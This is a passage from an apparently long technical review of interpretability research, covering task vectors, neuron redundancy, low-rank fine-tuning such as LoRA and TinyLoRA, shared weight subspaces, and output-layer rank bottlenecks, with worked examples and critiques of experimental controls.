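In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a much larger set of tasks. They took 3,096 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, had other models write at least 30 examples of each, and tested Hendel-style vectors in Llama-3-8B. Because many tasks have no single right answer, another language model graded the results.

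One vector was enough to make the model translate a sentence into French or turn "It's crucial to save water" into a command. But one vector was not enough for tasks such as sorting items by type. Given "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with the vector listed the three words in several orders, whereas after seeing examples it labeled each word, as in "Banana: Fruit". Across the tasks, answers scored higher for having the right form than for being correct, so the vector often conveyed little more than the kind of answer to give.

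Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that such tasks need a separate vector for each part. They tested this by having the model turn descriptions of cars into short records in JSON, a structured text format, giving each car's colour, city and model. They saved the activations at the punctuation marks in the last example's record and inserted each one at the matching point in a new record. In one case, inserting the activation from the colon before "Berlin" made the model write the beginning of "Sydney", the correct city for the new car. The activation encoded the task of giving a city, and the model got the city from the new car's description.

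| Next token to produce | No vector | One vector before the record | A vector for each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Label "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Label "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

*Average probability of the right token over 100 descriptions.*

The single vector added almost nothing. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the experimenters inserted that vector once, before the record began, but inserted each of the others immediately before the token it was supposed to affect. Inserting the single vector again at every step would have shown how much of the difference is due to distance. Distance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the single vector failed even on the first label, which comes almost immediately after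 it. The experiment also used only one model.

### What one vector cannot represent

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a mathematical reason why one vector should fail on some tasks. Their argument uses a simplified transformer whose attention is linear, which makes it possible to work out what the model does with its examples. Each example pairs an input vector x with an output vector y. Up to a scaling factor, one attention layer answers a new query q with

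answer = y₁ × (x₁·q) + y₂ × (x₂·q) + …

This is the same as multiplying q by a matrix, and each independent example can raise the matrix's rank by one. Dong and colleagues conjecture that an inserted task vector works like a single example that combines all the examples in the original prompt. If so, the matrix has rank one, and every answer is a multiple of the same vector.

Consider a task in which the model must change the case of a letter, turning "a" into "A" and "A" into "a". Let a = (1, 0) and A = (0, 1). With one example in each direction, the answer is

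A × (a·q) + a × (A·q)

The corresponding matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). It has rank two and correctly turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and vice versa. Adding the two examples blends them into one, with input a + A = (1, 1) and output A + a = (1, 1). The matrix then has two identical rows, both (1, 1), and turns either letter into (1, 1), an equal mixture of "a" and "A".

Other blends can't solve the task exactly either. If a rank-one matrix turned a into A and A into a, both letters would have to be multiples of the same vector, so A = c × a for some number c. Applying the matrix again gives a = c × A = c² × a, so c must be 1 or −1. The only possible two-way tasks are therefore copying the input and reversing its sign.

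Dong and colleagues tested this on the original Llama-7B, with ten examples in the prompt. They combined ordinary tasks with their inverses, so the model had to work out from each query whether to apply the task or its inverse.

| Task | One way, examples | One way, vector | Both ways, examples | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99 | 95 | 80 | 41 |
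| Singular to plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |
| English to French | 83 | 84 | 54 | 35 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83 | 73 |

*Accuracy in percent. Antonyms have no separate reverse task.*

On the upper and lower case task, the model is always right with examples, but with the vector it often gives the right letter in the wrong case, much like the mixture in the small example. The French result is less informative because the two-way task is hard for the model even with examples. Dong and colleagues count antonyms as a case of reversing the sign, but antonyms may survive for the simpler reason that "give the opposite" is the same instruction in both directions.

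Taken literally, the proof would also rule out using a single vector for the one-way task. A rank-one matrix could not turn "a" into "A" and also "b" into "B", because those answers are not multiples of one vector either. Yet a single vector gets 91% on that task. The later layers must therefore supply some knowledge of the letters, and in principle they might also already contain an operation for switching case that a single vector could select. So the evidence that one vector falls short comes from the experiment, not the proof.

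The experiment has another possible explanation. If the prompt that produced the vector ended with a lower-case letter, the vector may encode only "make it upper case", which would be right about half the time. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that models prepare only the part of a task that is due next. Checking whether each vector always errs in the same direction would distinguish the two explanations.

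Using more vectors helps a little. Dong and colleagues gave Llama-13B four examples of two-way tasks and inserted vectors at every arrow in the prompt. Accuracy was 73%, compared with 70% with one vector and 67% with the examples alone. The vector can also depend on the query. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) computes it from the model's activation for the query, using a matrix fitted in advance. Replacing the matrix with a small two-layer network improved accuracy further, to about 78%. The examples' contribution therefore seems to vary with the query, and a fixed vector can't reproduce that variation.

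### Facts and neurons

Recalling a fact depends partly on the MLP blocks, where the information is spread out in another sense. A neuron is one entry in the longer list of numbers inside an MLP block. It adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, as Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). If a fact passed through a few neurons, switching them off should stop the model from recalling it.

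In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. They found that they generally had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to that fact, and they form several paths to the answer.

Unrelated facts can still share a neuron. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two facts share this neuron because their answers contain the same word, so it probably would not help with a question about Peru. It is very different from the individual weights in OLMo that ruin all of the model's predictions when set to zero. A model can need a few specific weights to work at all and still store each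 fact with plenty of redundancy.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons at different depths can add to the same direction. So a fact stored across many neurons could still reach the rest of the model as one vector.

### A shared stage further on

Nearly all of these findings are compatible with a common bottleneck later in the network. The different vectors for open and multiple-choice antonym tasks would then trigger the same later operation. The J-space is one candidate for this bottleneck, since several questions about a country can use the same representation there.

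Some evidence supports this reply. A head's output from multiple-choice prompts can restore answers to open questions, so the later layers must be able to use it in both cases. Davidson and colleagues studied the heads that instructions and examples share, and found that activations from the two kinds of prompt were more alike in later layers. They also took instruction vectors from models that had been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. In three of the original models, these vectors worked almost as well as in the post-trained versions. Those models could evidently carry out a task from an instruction vector even if they were poor at producing one.

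However, every route ends at the same unembedding, so some convergence just before it is guaranteed. A meaningful bottleneck would have to come early enough to represent the task, such as "find the opposite", and not just the finished answer. To test for one, researchers could copy a small set of later directions from a run with a written instruction into a multiple-choice run on another task. If the model switched to the first run's task, those directions would be carrying the choice of task in both formats. None of these studies tried this.

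The findings about format and instructions rule out treating one function vector as *the* model's representation of a task. They don't rule out every common bottleneck, because they concern how the task gets into the later layers, not what happens there. Similarly, the neuron result is evidence against a bottleneck made of a few neurons, but not against one made of a few directions.

The evidence on timing is stronger. Li and colleagues searched the layers for the state that transferred each task best, and even that state's effect faded over longer answers. If a later layer had held a whole chain of subtasks in a form that could be copied, the search should have found it. The results on car records support the same conclusion, although Tikhonov and colleagues took those vectors from a single layer. Any shared stage would therefore have to take in new information for each part of the answer,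 presumably from the cached prompt.

The failure on two-way tasks only partly supports this view. It is good evidence that one fixed vector is not enough, whichever explanation of the failure is right. But a later stage would not need to represent both directions at once, because by then the model has seen the query and needs only one of them, such as "make it upper case".

All of these results are compatible with a small shared stage that holds only what the model needs for the next few words. Such a stage would be easy to miss, because most of these experiments copy a single state from the end of the prompt, and the stage's contents would have changed by the time the model reached the second part of its answer.

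## What low-rank fine-tuning says about shared processing

A shared stage is hard to detect in activations if its contents change from word to word. Weights stay fixed while a model runs, so some researchers have looked for common structure there instead. They mostly study fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a particular task. Fine-tuning often needs to change very little, and the changes for different tasks can look alike. These findings describe how training changes a model, so they don't by themselves show that the model routes those tasks through a common bottleneck when it runs.

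### Counting the numbers a task needs

The standard way to measure how much training has to change comes from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They trained networks without letting each weight move freely:

full weights = starting weights + fixed random matrix × a few trained numbers

The random matrix turns a short list of numbers into a change to every weight in the network. Training adjusts only the short list, which starts at zero. The experimenter repeats the training with longer and longer lists until the network reaches a set share, usually 90%, of the performance it gets from ordinary training. The length of the shortest list that works is the task's intrinsic dimension.

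One of their examples can be checked by hand. The task is to choose 1,000 numbers so that the first hundred add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. The numbers must meet only ten conditions, so the intrinsic dimension is 10, and there are 990 independent ways to change a solution while keeping all ten sums correct.

A network for recognising handwritten digits had 199,210 weights but an intrinsic dimension of about 750. Other tasks required many more trained numbers. A larger network needed 190,000 to learn digits with random labels, which a network can only memorise. A network with 1.2 million weights needed more than 500,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

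Li and colleagues also found that the choice of random matrix hardly mattered. This weakens the case for using a low intrinsic dimension as evidence of a shared route. If almost any subspace of the right size works, we can't use the successful one to identify which part of the network the task depends on.

Even two tasks that succeed in the same subspace may have no weights in common. Suppose a network has four weights, all starting at zero. Task A needs the first two to add up to 3, and task B needs the last two to add up to 4. Let the random matrix be the single column (1, 2, −1, 3), so that training adjusts one number, v:

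v = 1 gives (1, 2, −1, 3), and 1 + 2 = 3, which solves task A

v = 2 gives (2, 4, −2, 6), and −2 + 6 = 4, which solves task B

Both tasks have an intrinsic dimension of 1, and the same direction solves both. Yet task A depends only on the first two weights and task B only on the last two.

### Pretraining lowers the count

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied this method to language models already trained on large amounts of text. RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, reached 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance with 207 trained numbers on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 on QQP, a similar task with about a hundred times as many training examples. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP.

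The 90% target is fairly lenient on tasks like these. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, the target is 76.5%. Guessing gets 50% on yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, so a model can meet the target with only about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

The trends are more informative than the individual counts. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 training steps. The intrinsic dimension fell throughout pretraining, even though pretraining didn't include those tasks, and it stayed higher for the harder ones. Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, but that comparison used existing models that different groups had trained in different ways, because training a matched series would have cost too much.

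The digit networks started from random weights, and their intrinsic dimension changed by only a third while their number of weights changed 24-fold. Large pretrained models probably differ because they already have most of what a new task requires. A small update can then be enough, just as a one-line command can start a long program that is already installed. The size of the update needed would then depend on what the model has already learned.

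Aghajanyan and colleagues suggest a similar reading. They treat the short list as a description of the task in terms of what the model already knows, so one could store many tasks as separate lists alongside one copy of the original weights. Their measurement doesn't compare one task's list with another's.

### LoRA and thirteen trained numbers

Engineers who want to fine-tune a model cheaply mostly use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The low-rank matrix that it adds to a frozen matrix W is the product of two thin trained matrices, B and A:

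new weights = W + BA

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, a LoRA update of rank 8 has 65,536 trained numbers, or 0.39% as many as W has entries. The discovery is that such a restricted update works so well. Its low rank is not a discovery about the task, because the engineer chooses the rank before training begins.

LoRA can't go below a certain size, because even at rank 1 each thin matrix must be as long as the model is wide. For Llama-3-8B this means about three million trained numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed this limit with a method called TinyLoRA:

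new weights = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W. Vᵀ measures the input along the few directions to which W responds most strongly, Σ contains the strengths of those responses, and U contains the corresponding output directions. The small matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many matrices across the network can share. In the main experiments, TinyLoRA used only the two strongest directions of each matrix, so it could recombine signals that the matrix already carried strongly but couldn't add new output directions.

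Morris and colleagues used TinyLoRA to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They trained it by reinforcement learning: the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes attempts like those that reach the right answer more likely. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% when they trained only 13 numbers, and to 95% when they trained 120. On a wider set of six maths tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 53.2% with 196. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

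Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little to hold a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had one. Morris and colleagues suggest that it had the knowledge and needed to change only its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Their figures offer some support. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 76% on GSM8K in one set-up and 88% in the other, so a large part of the gain in the first may have come from presenting answers properly rather than from better reasoning.

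The count also depends on the training method. When the model instead learned by imitating worked solutions, training 13 numbers raised accuracy only to 83%, and training 120 raised it only to 84%. Morris and colleagues estimate that imitation needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. They think this is because imitation also trains the model to reproduce a worked solution's many incidental choices of wording, while a reward depends only on whether an attempt succeeded. Since the test problems are the same in both cases, a small count partly reflects how little information the model had to learn from training, and can't be a direct measure of the machinery that solves the problems.

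Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to get the same result, possibly because they had seen similar problems during pretraining. All the tests were in maths, so they don't show that 13 numbers would be enough to improve a model's translations. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed smaller updates, which extends the trend reported in 2020 to reinforcement learning.

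*Neural Thickets* (2026) provides more evidence that useful abilities are easy to bring out in pretrained models. It reports that random changes to the weights of a large, well-pretrained model often make it better at some task. Trying many random changes, keeping the best and having the resulting models vote was competitive with standard reinforcement learning. In small models, such improvements were too rare to find by chance. If so many random changes help, the success of training only a few numbers doesn't point to any particular part of the model.

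Small updates are also useful for deriving mathematical guarantees about how a trained model will perform on new problems, because these guarantees require extreme compression of the update. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives them using TinyLoRA, with as few as one trained number.

### Common directions in hundreds of models

The case for shared processing would be stronger if the updates for different tasks occupied the same few directions. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) claim that they do. They propose more broadly that, in each layer, networks with the same architecture converge on one small subspace of weights, largely regardless of their task, data and starting point. They analysed more than 1,200 networks, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B,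 about 500 vision transformers (image classifiers), 177 GPT-2 models and 50 versions of Llama-3-8B.

An adapter is the pair of thin matrices, A and B, that LoRA trains. The Mistral adapters have rank 16, so each has 16 vectors in A and 16 in B per layer. For each layer, Kaushik and colleagues pooled the 8,000 A vectors from all 500 adapters, subtracted their average and applied PCA. They did the same for B. In every layer, 16 or fewer directions contained most of the variance. To rebuild an adapter, they projected its vectors onto the leading directions.

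They then tried this on nine tasks whose adapters they had not used to find the directions. The score measures how closely the model's wording matches a reference answer.

| Adapters used to find the directions | Score on the nine held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Original adapters, not rebuilt | 73.7 |
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |

With 450 adapters, directions from other tasks were almost enough to rebuild the adapter for a new task. But if the same few directions served every task, we might expect 50 adapters to be enough to find them. The steady improvement as adapters were added suggests that either some tasks need directions that a small sample misses or estimates from a small sample are noisy.

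The 16 shared directions could also be an artifact of how the rank-16 adapters were initialized. LoRA training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. If all 500 runs used the same random seed, they started with the same 16 vectors in A. If those vectors moved only a little during training, they would look like 16 directions on which the tasks had converged. This could explain much of the pattern in A, but it can't explain shared directions in B. Training adapters from different seeds would show whether the shared directions in A come from initialization.

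Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that different pairs of A and B can have exactly the same product. They analyze the particular A and B that training produced, but note that one could decompose the product BA instead.

### The effect of a common starting point

For vision transformers, GPT-2 and Llama, the analysis used the models' whole weights rather than their changes during fine-tuning. Models that start from the same weights will then look alike even if fine-tuning changes them in unrelated ways. Suppose the starting weights are (100, 50, 20), and that one task changes them by (0, 0, 1) and another by (0, 1, 0):

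first model = (100, 50, 21)

second model = (100, 51, 20)

The two models have a cosine similarity above 0.999, but the two changes are perpendicular.

Subtracting an average before PCA doesn't solve this. In the simplest version of the method, the average is one vector for the whole matrix, so most of the starting matrix stays in the data and can determine the leading directions. Averaging each weight over all the models instead puts the starting weights in the average, which every reconstruction adds back. Either way, a rebuilt model recovers much of the original model's ability without relying on structure the tasks share.

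This makes the result for vision transformers hard to interpret. Kaushik and colleagues used a 16-dimensional subspace to rebuild all but the first and last layers of five models that they had not used in the analysis. Average accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 91.3% for the originals. They describe the 500 models in the analysis as having varied starting points. An anonymous commenter in lukeplato's 2025 Hacker News thread, *The universal weight subspace hypothesis*, objected that the 500 models were all fine-tunes of the same base model. If the commenter is right, the experiment mainly shows that fine-tunes stay close to where they started.

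The models are also less diverse than you might expect from their number. More than half of the GPT-2 models come from one uploader's series and are named after different combinations of the same sixteen or so software projects.

The best answer to the objection about a common starting point is an experiment with nine ResNet-50 image networks, each trained from its own random weights on a different set of images. The sets included everyday objects, faces, house numbers and medical scans. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five of the networks, each using directions shared by the other eight. With enough directions to cover 60% of the variance, the rebuilt networks averaged 56.69% accuracy. This rose to 77.91% at 80% of the variance and 80.85% at 95%, compared with 81.00% for the originals.

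These directions have far fewer entries than the ones in a language model, however. A convolutional network like ResNet-50 slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. The analysis treats each kernel as a separate vector, and a 3 by 3 kernel has only nine entries, so the shared subspace for such a layer has at most nine dimensions. A rebuilt network also keeps its own coefficients for every kernel, about 2.1 million in total at the 80% setting. The networks evidently tend to learn similar small patterns, but they can combine those patterns in completely different ways. And since each network does only one task, the experiment can't show that several tasks inside one network share the same processing.

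### Learning a new task in the shared directions

Kaushik and colleagues also froze the shared directions and trained only the coefficients for a new task. A vision transformer with 10,000 trained coefficients reached 90.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, compared with 92.8% with all 86 million weights trained. On a set of flower photographs the gap was wider, 90.1% against 98.8%. On six language tasks with RoBERTa-base, the method and ordinary LoRA both averaged about 84%.

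These results show that the directions are useful, but not that they work better than random ones. Random subspaces can also work well. In the experiments on intrinsic dimension, fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large in them took only a few hundred trained numbers. Testing whether the directions are better would require comparing them with random directions, using the same number of coefficients. Kaushik and colleagues instead compare them with full training for images and with LoRA for language, which addresses only the practical question of efficiency.

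They did run one control on the Mistral adapters, rebuilding them from the directions that PCA ranked lower, and performance was far worse. But PCA ranks directions by how much variance they capture, so the lower-ranked ones probably preserve less of each adapter. Comparisons of activation subspaces have the same imbalance unless each edit removes the same squared length.

### Compressing weight differences

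A weight difference is a model's fine-tuned weights minus its original weights, so analysing weight differences removes the common starting point from the data. In *Task Vector Bases*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) analysed them for collections of up to 20 tasks. They call these differences "task vectors", but they are not the activation vectors of the same name. Engineers can add several weight differences to the original model to get one model that handles several tasks, but storing them all takes a lot of space. Zeng and colleagues therefore replaced them with a smaller number of weighted averages, chosen to reproduce the original differences as closely as possible.

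In one experiment, the weight differences from fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on 12 language tasks were compressed from 12 into three. When they were combined using a method that first picks out the weights most relevant to each task, average accuracy was 73.3% with the compressed three, 75.9% with all 12, and 61.9% with three of the originals chosen at random. This suggests that the differences overlap in useful ways. But when they were combined by simple addition, compression lowered accuracy from 62.6% to 47.2%, hardly better than the 45.3% for a random three. The apparent amount of shared structure therefore depends heavily on how the models are combined.

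A compressed collection can also look good because the uncompressed one is poor. On 20 image tasks, a small vision transformer scored 55.6% before fine-tuning, while separately fine-tuned models averaged 89.8%. Adding all the differences gave 60.5%, compressing them to ten gave 61.3%, and using a random ten gave 61.1%. Compression didn't reduce accuracy, but adding the differences together had already removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. If the tasks had all needed the same change, combining the differences should have done much less damage.

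Subtracting a task's weight difference from the original model, which makes the model worse at that task, is a better test of whether compression preserves what is specific to each task. For eight image tasks in another vision transformer, subtracting the full differences lowered accuracy on the target task from 55.4% to 21.3% on average. Subtracting differences rebuilt from four weighted averages lowered it to 25.5%, and subtracting those rebuilt by PCA lowered it to 19.0%. Four vectors therefore held enough information to reduce accuracy on each of the eight tasks.

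As a control, Zeng and colleagues projected the differences onto four random directions, which left accuracy at 49.4%. This control matches the number of dimensions but not the size of the edit. Four random directions in a space with tens of millions of dimensions capture almost nothing of any given vector, so the control barely changes the model.

Eight weight differences span at most eight dimensions, however many weights the model has and however unrelated the tasks are. So the fact that a few vectors describe these collections is also not enough to call them low-dimensional. Reducing eight vectors to four is a modest compression, which shows some overlap between the tasks but is far from showing that they all pass through one common bottleneck.

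### Controls that would separate the explanations

Kaushik and colleagues leave experiments that isolate individual factors to future work. The other studies mostly aimed to make training or storage more efficient, which doesn't require knowing why a small update works. So several ordinary explanations for shared low-rank structure have not been ruled out.

| Possible explanation | Control that would test it | What the studies did |
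|---|---|---|
| The models started from the same weights | Fine-tune several separately pretrained language models on the same tasks and analyse only the changes | Kaushik and colleagues used separately trained image networks; Zeng and colleagues analysed changes, but from one starting model at a time |
| LoRA imposes low rank, or the adapters share a random seed | Fine-tune one model on the same tasks with LoRA and without it, using different seeds | Kaushik and colleagues analysed both adapters and whole models, but from different base models and tasks |
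| Many other subspaces would work as well | Use random directions, matching both the number of coefficients and the squared length retained | Zeng and colleagues matched only the dimension; Kaushik and colleagues used leftover directions |
| A small update switches on large existing machinery | Ablate components before and after fine-tuning to see which ones the task needs | Morris and colleagues propose a version of this explanation but do not test it this way |

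Even if an experiment ruled out the first three explanations, it would show only that the tasks benefit from a common change to the model, and they could do so without sharing the components it affects. A single adjustment that makes a model write longer solutions might help with algebra, chemistry and law, while the model still uses different components for each. Conversely, two tasks could rely on the same attention heads but need updates in different directions, because one update has to strengthen what the heads do and the other has to redirect it.

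The Mistral adapters offer a fairly direct way to connect the two questions. In layers where the adapted matrix reads from the residual stream, the shared directions in A are directions in the model's activations. An experimenter could remove the activations' components along these directions while the original model performs many different tasks, and remove equally large components along other directions as a control. If only the first edit made most of the tasks fail, the shared directions would also matter for processing. Copying the components along these directions from one task's run into another's would then show whether they carry task content or are only something every task needs.

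## Bottlenecks that come from the architecture or from the test

Engineers choose the low rank of LoRA updates, and some parts of a language model are also narrow by design. The clearest case is the output layer, which uses a residual stream with a few thousand entries to compute a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. Every task goes through this layer, so its limited rank is not evidence of what the model learned. The way an experiment removes or copies activations can also make a bottleneck appear where there is none, or hide a real one.

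### The output layer

A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the final state with that token's vector in the unembedding. Suppose the state has only two entries and the vocabulary has five tokens:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0), D = (0, −1), E = (1, 1)

Three prompts that lead to different states then give these logits:

| State | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
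| (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The third row is the sum of the first two. Any other prompt would also give some combination of those two rows, so the table has rank 2 however many prompts we add. In general, the rank of the logits can't exceed the width of the state. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by at most one.

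Even with this restriction, the model can make any of the five tokens the most likely. A, B and E each come first in one of the rows above, and the states (−1, 0) and (0, −1) would put C and D first. Multiplying a state by a larger number pushes the leading token's probability towards 1. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a width of two is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any desired precision, for a vocabulary of any size. But some combinations are impossible. For example, A and C can never be the only two tokens tied for most likely, because their logits are equal only when both are 0, and then either B or D has a logit at least as high.

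The final state carries the task content for the next token, but it takes up the full width of the residual stream. A common bottleneck would have to be a small part of that width.

### Low rank over whole sequences

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a low-rank pattern that the output layer does not force on the model. They paired each of up to 10,000 beginning passages with each of up to 10,000 continuations. Each row of their matrix lists the logits that the model gives after one beginning followed by each continuation.

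The width of the output layer limits the rank for any single continuation, but not for the whole matrix. In the extreme case of width 1, every set of logits is a multiple of one fixed vector, but the multiple can depend on the beginning and the continuation in any way at all. With two of each, the multiples could be:

beginning 1: 1, 0

beginning 2: 0, 1

These rows are independent, so the matrix has rank 2. The same pattern with a thousand beginnings and a thousand continuations would have rank 1,000.

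The matrices from real models were much simpler than this. Golowich and colleagues found that the strength of the *i*th strongest independent pattern in the matrix was roughly proportional to *i* to the power −α. If α is above ½, a fixed rank is enough for a given accuracy however large the matrix becomes, but if α is below ½, the rank has to grow with the matrix. They measured an α of 0.536 for OLMo-7B and 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1B, so the structure seems to come from training and not from the architecture.

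However, the fitted α of 0.536 is only just above the threshold. The paper's error bound is proportional to the rank raised to the power ½ − α, so halving it would take a rank about 200 million times larger. The fitted α also tended to fall slightly as the matrices grew, which makes it hard to be confident about what would happen with all possible text.

In a more practical demonstration, Golowich and colleagues used the low rank to generate text. They expressed a target prompt as a weighted combination of thousands of other prompts, then wrote its continuation by combining the model's logits for those other prompts. This worked fairly well even when the other prompts were scrambled nonsense. The predictions were closer to the model's normal output than the predictions the same model made when given only the last five tokens. But finding the weights required running the model on the target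 prompt first.

They also prove that if a model's matrix had an exact rank of, say, 100, a simple system that stores 100 numbers and updates them with each new token could reproduce the model's outputs. This doesn't show that the transformer itself contains such a state. They also tested scientific papers, code and maths, but only separately, so we don't know how much of the structure these kinds of text share.

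### Whether the output layer harms training

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer slows down learning. During training, the model's error has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, but the signal sent back to earlier layers (the gradient) has to fit into the width of the state. Suppose that in the five-token example, at the state (1, 1), A and C are each 0.02 too unlikely, and B and D are each 0.02 too likely. The signal for each entry of the state is the sum of the errors, weighted by the tokens' vectors:

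first entry: −0.02 × 1 + (−0.02) × (−1) = 0

second entry: 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0

The errors cancel out, and the earlier layers learn nothing from them.

In five families of real models, 95–99% of the gradient's length disappeared in this way. To test whether this matters, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about two billion weights each, using the same layers but capping the output layer's rank at values from 32 to 4,096. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss 16 times faster. They also invented a language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A transformer could in principle learn this language perfectly, but theirs failed to learn it when the vocabulary reached 131,072 symbols.

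Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts the measurement but disputes the conclusion. A low-rank output layer also restricts which predictions the model can make, so the slower training might not come from the gradient. Murugan separated the two effects by keeping the predictions normal and reducing only the rank of the gradient sent back. In a model with 2.26 million weights, halving the gradient's rank raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the output layer's rank raised it by 0.180.

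The missing part of the error still trains the unembedding. In the example, the vectors for A and C would move towards the state and those for B and D away from it, which would reduce the errors even though the state does not change. In a smaller model, removing this part of the update raised the loss by 0.625.

Murugan's simpler explanation for the failure on repeated symbols is that the model saw too few independent examples of each symbol. A sequence of 64 identical symbols gives the model 64 chances to predict but only one independent example, and at the largest vocabulary the model saw about five separate sequences per symbol. In a modified version of the task, a model given 128 predictions per symbol reached 100% accuracy when these came from 128 separate sequences, and 26.6% when they came from two.

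This is a good reply to the original evidence, but it doesn't settle the question for large models. Murugan's largest model is nearly a thousand times smaller than Godey and Artzi's, and blocking directions that normally get through can't show what would happen if more got through. Murugan tried several extra routes for the missing signal, and none reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. Godey and Artzi's attempted fixes made learning slower. So the compression is real, but nobody has established that it does harm. Even if it does, that would be evidence about the speed of learning, not about whether translation and arithmetic share any machinery.

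### Removing too much or too little

Removing a high-variance direction is a large edit, so without an energy-matched control like that of Shao and colleagues, a bottleneck can look stronger than it is. The size of this problem differs between models. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested single directions that carry information about a task, mostly in small four-layer models. As a control, Jiang removed random directions with about the same variance, which never reduced a model's above-chance accuracy by more than 0.4% of its original value.

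The opposite mistake is to remove a direction along which the activations hardly vary, which changes very little and makes the bottleneck look weaker than it is. Jiang found a case of this in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, when it had to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. The direction that a classifier used to read the answer had no more variance than a random direction, and removing it reduced the accuracy above guessing by 0.02%. Removing 256 directions that carried the answer reduced it by 89%, compared with 1.3% for 256 random ones. Researchers should therefore check a direction's variance before interpreting null results as well.

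### Readable information that may not be used

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences such as "([{}])". To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Simple classifiers could partly read the nesting depth of the brackets and the distance between them in the nesting structure from the activations. Removing the two main directions for distance did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing position to the correct open bracket reduced accuracy by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

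A bottleneck can therefore look stronger than it is when the only evidence is that information can be read from it. The control is to intervene, but before the layers that might use the information. The classifiers read the output of the last layer. Attention had already found the bracket by then, so removing the directions there would have been too late to disrupt the search.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed the corresponding directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to set how much weight each token gets. Attention to the correct bracket, normally about 0.98, fell by at least 0.78. The model evidently uses these directions to find the bracket, even though removing them from the residual stream had little effect.

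Their random control is also hard to interpret. Removing eight random dimensions lowered accuracy by 49 points, while removing eight distance dimensions lowered it by 1.5 points. The control matched only the number of dimensions, so the distance dimensions may simply have carried less of the activations' variance.

### Removing a direction but not the information

Information can survive after a direction is removed. Jiang gives the example of a model that stores the same number y in two entries, (y, y). A classifier that reads y from the first entry fails when an experimenter removes that entry, which changes the activation to (0, y), but a new classifier can read y from the second entry.

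The effect on the task depends on which entry the later layers use. If they use the second, performance stays the same and y looks unimportant, which can make a bottleneck look weaker than it is. If they use the first, performance collapses even though y is still available, which can make a bottleneck look stronger than it is.

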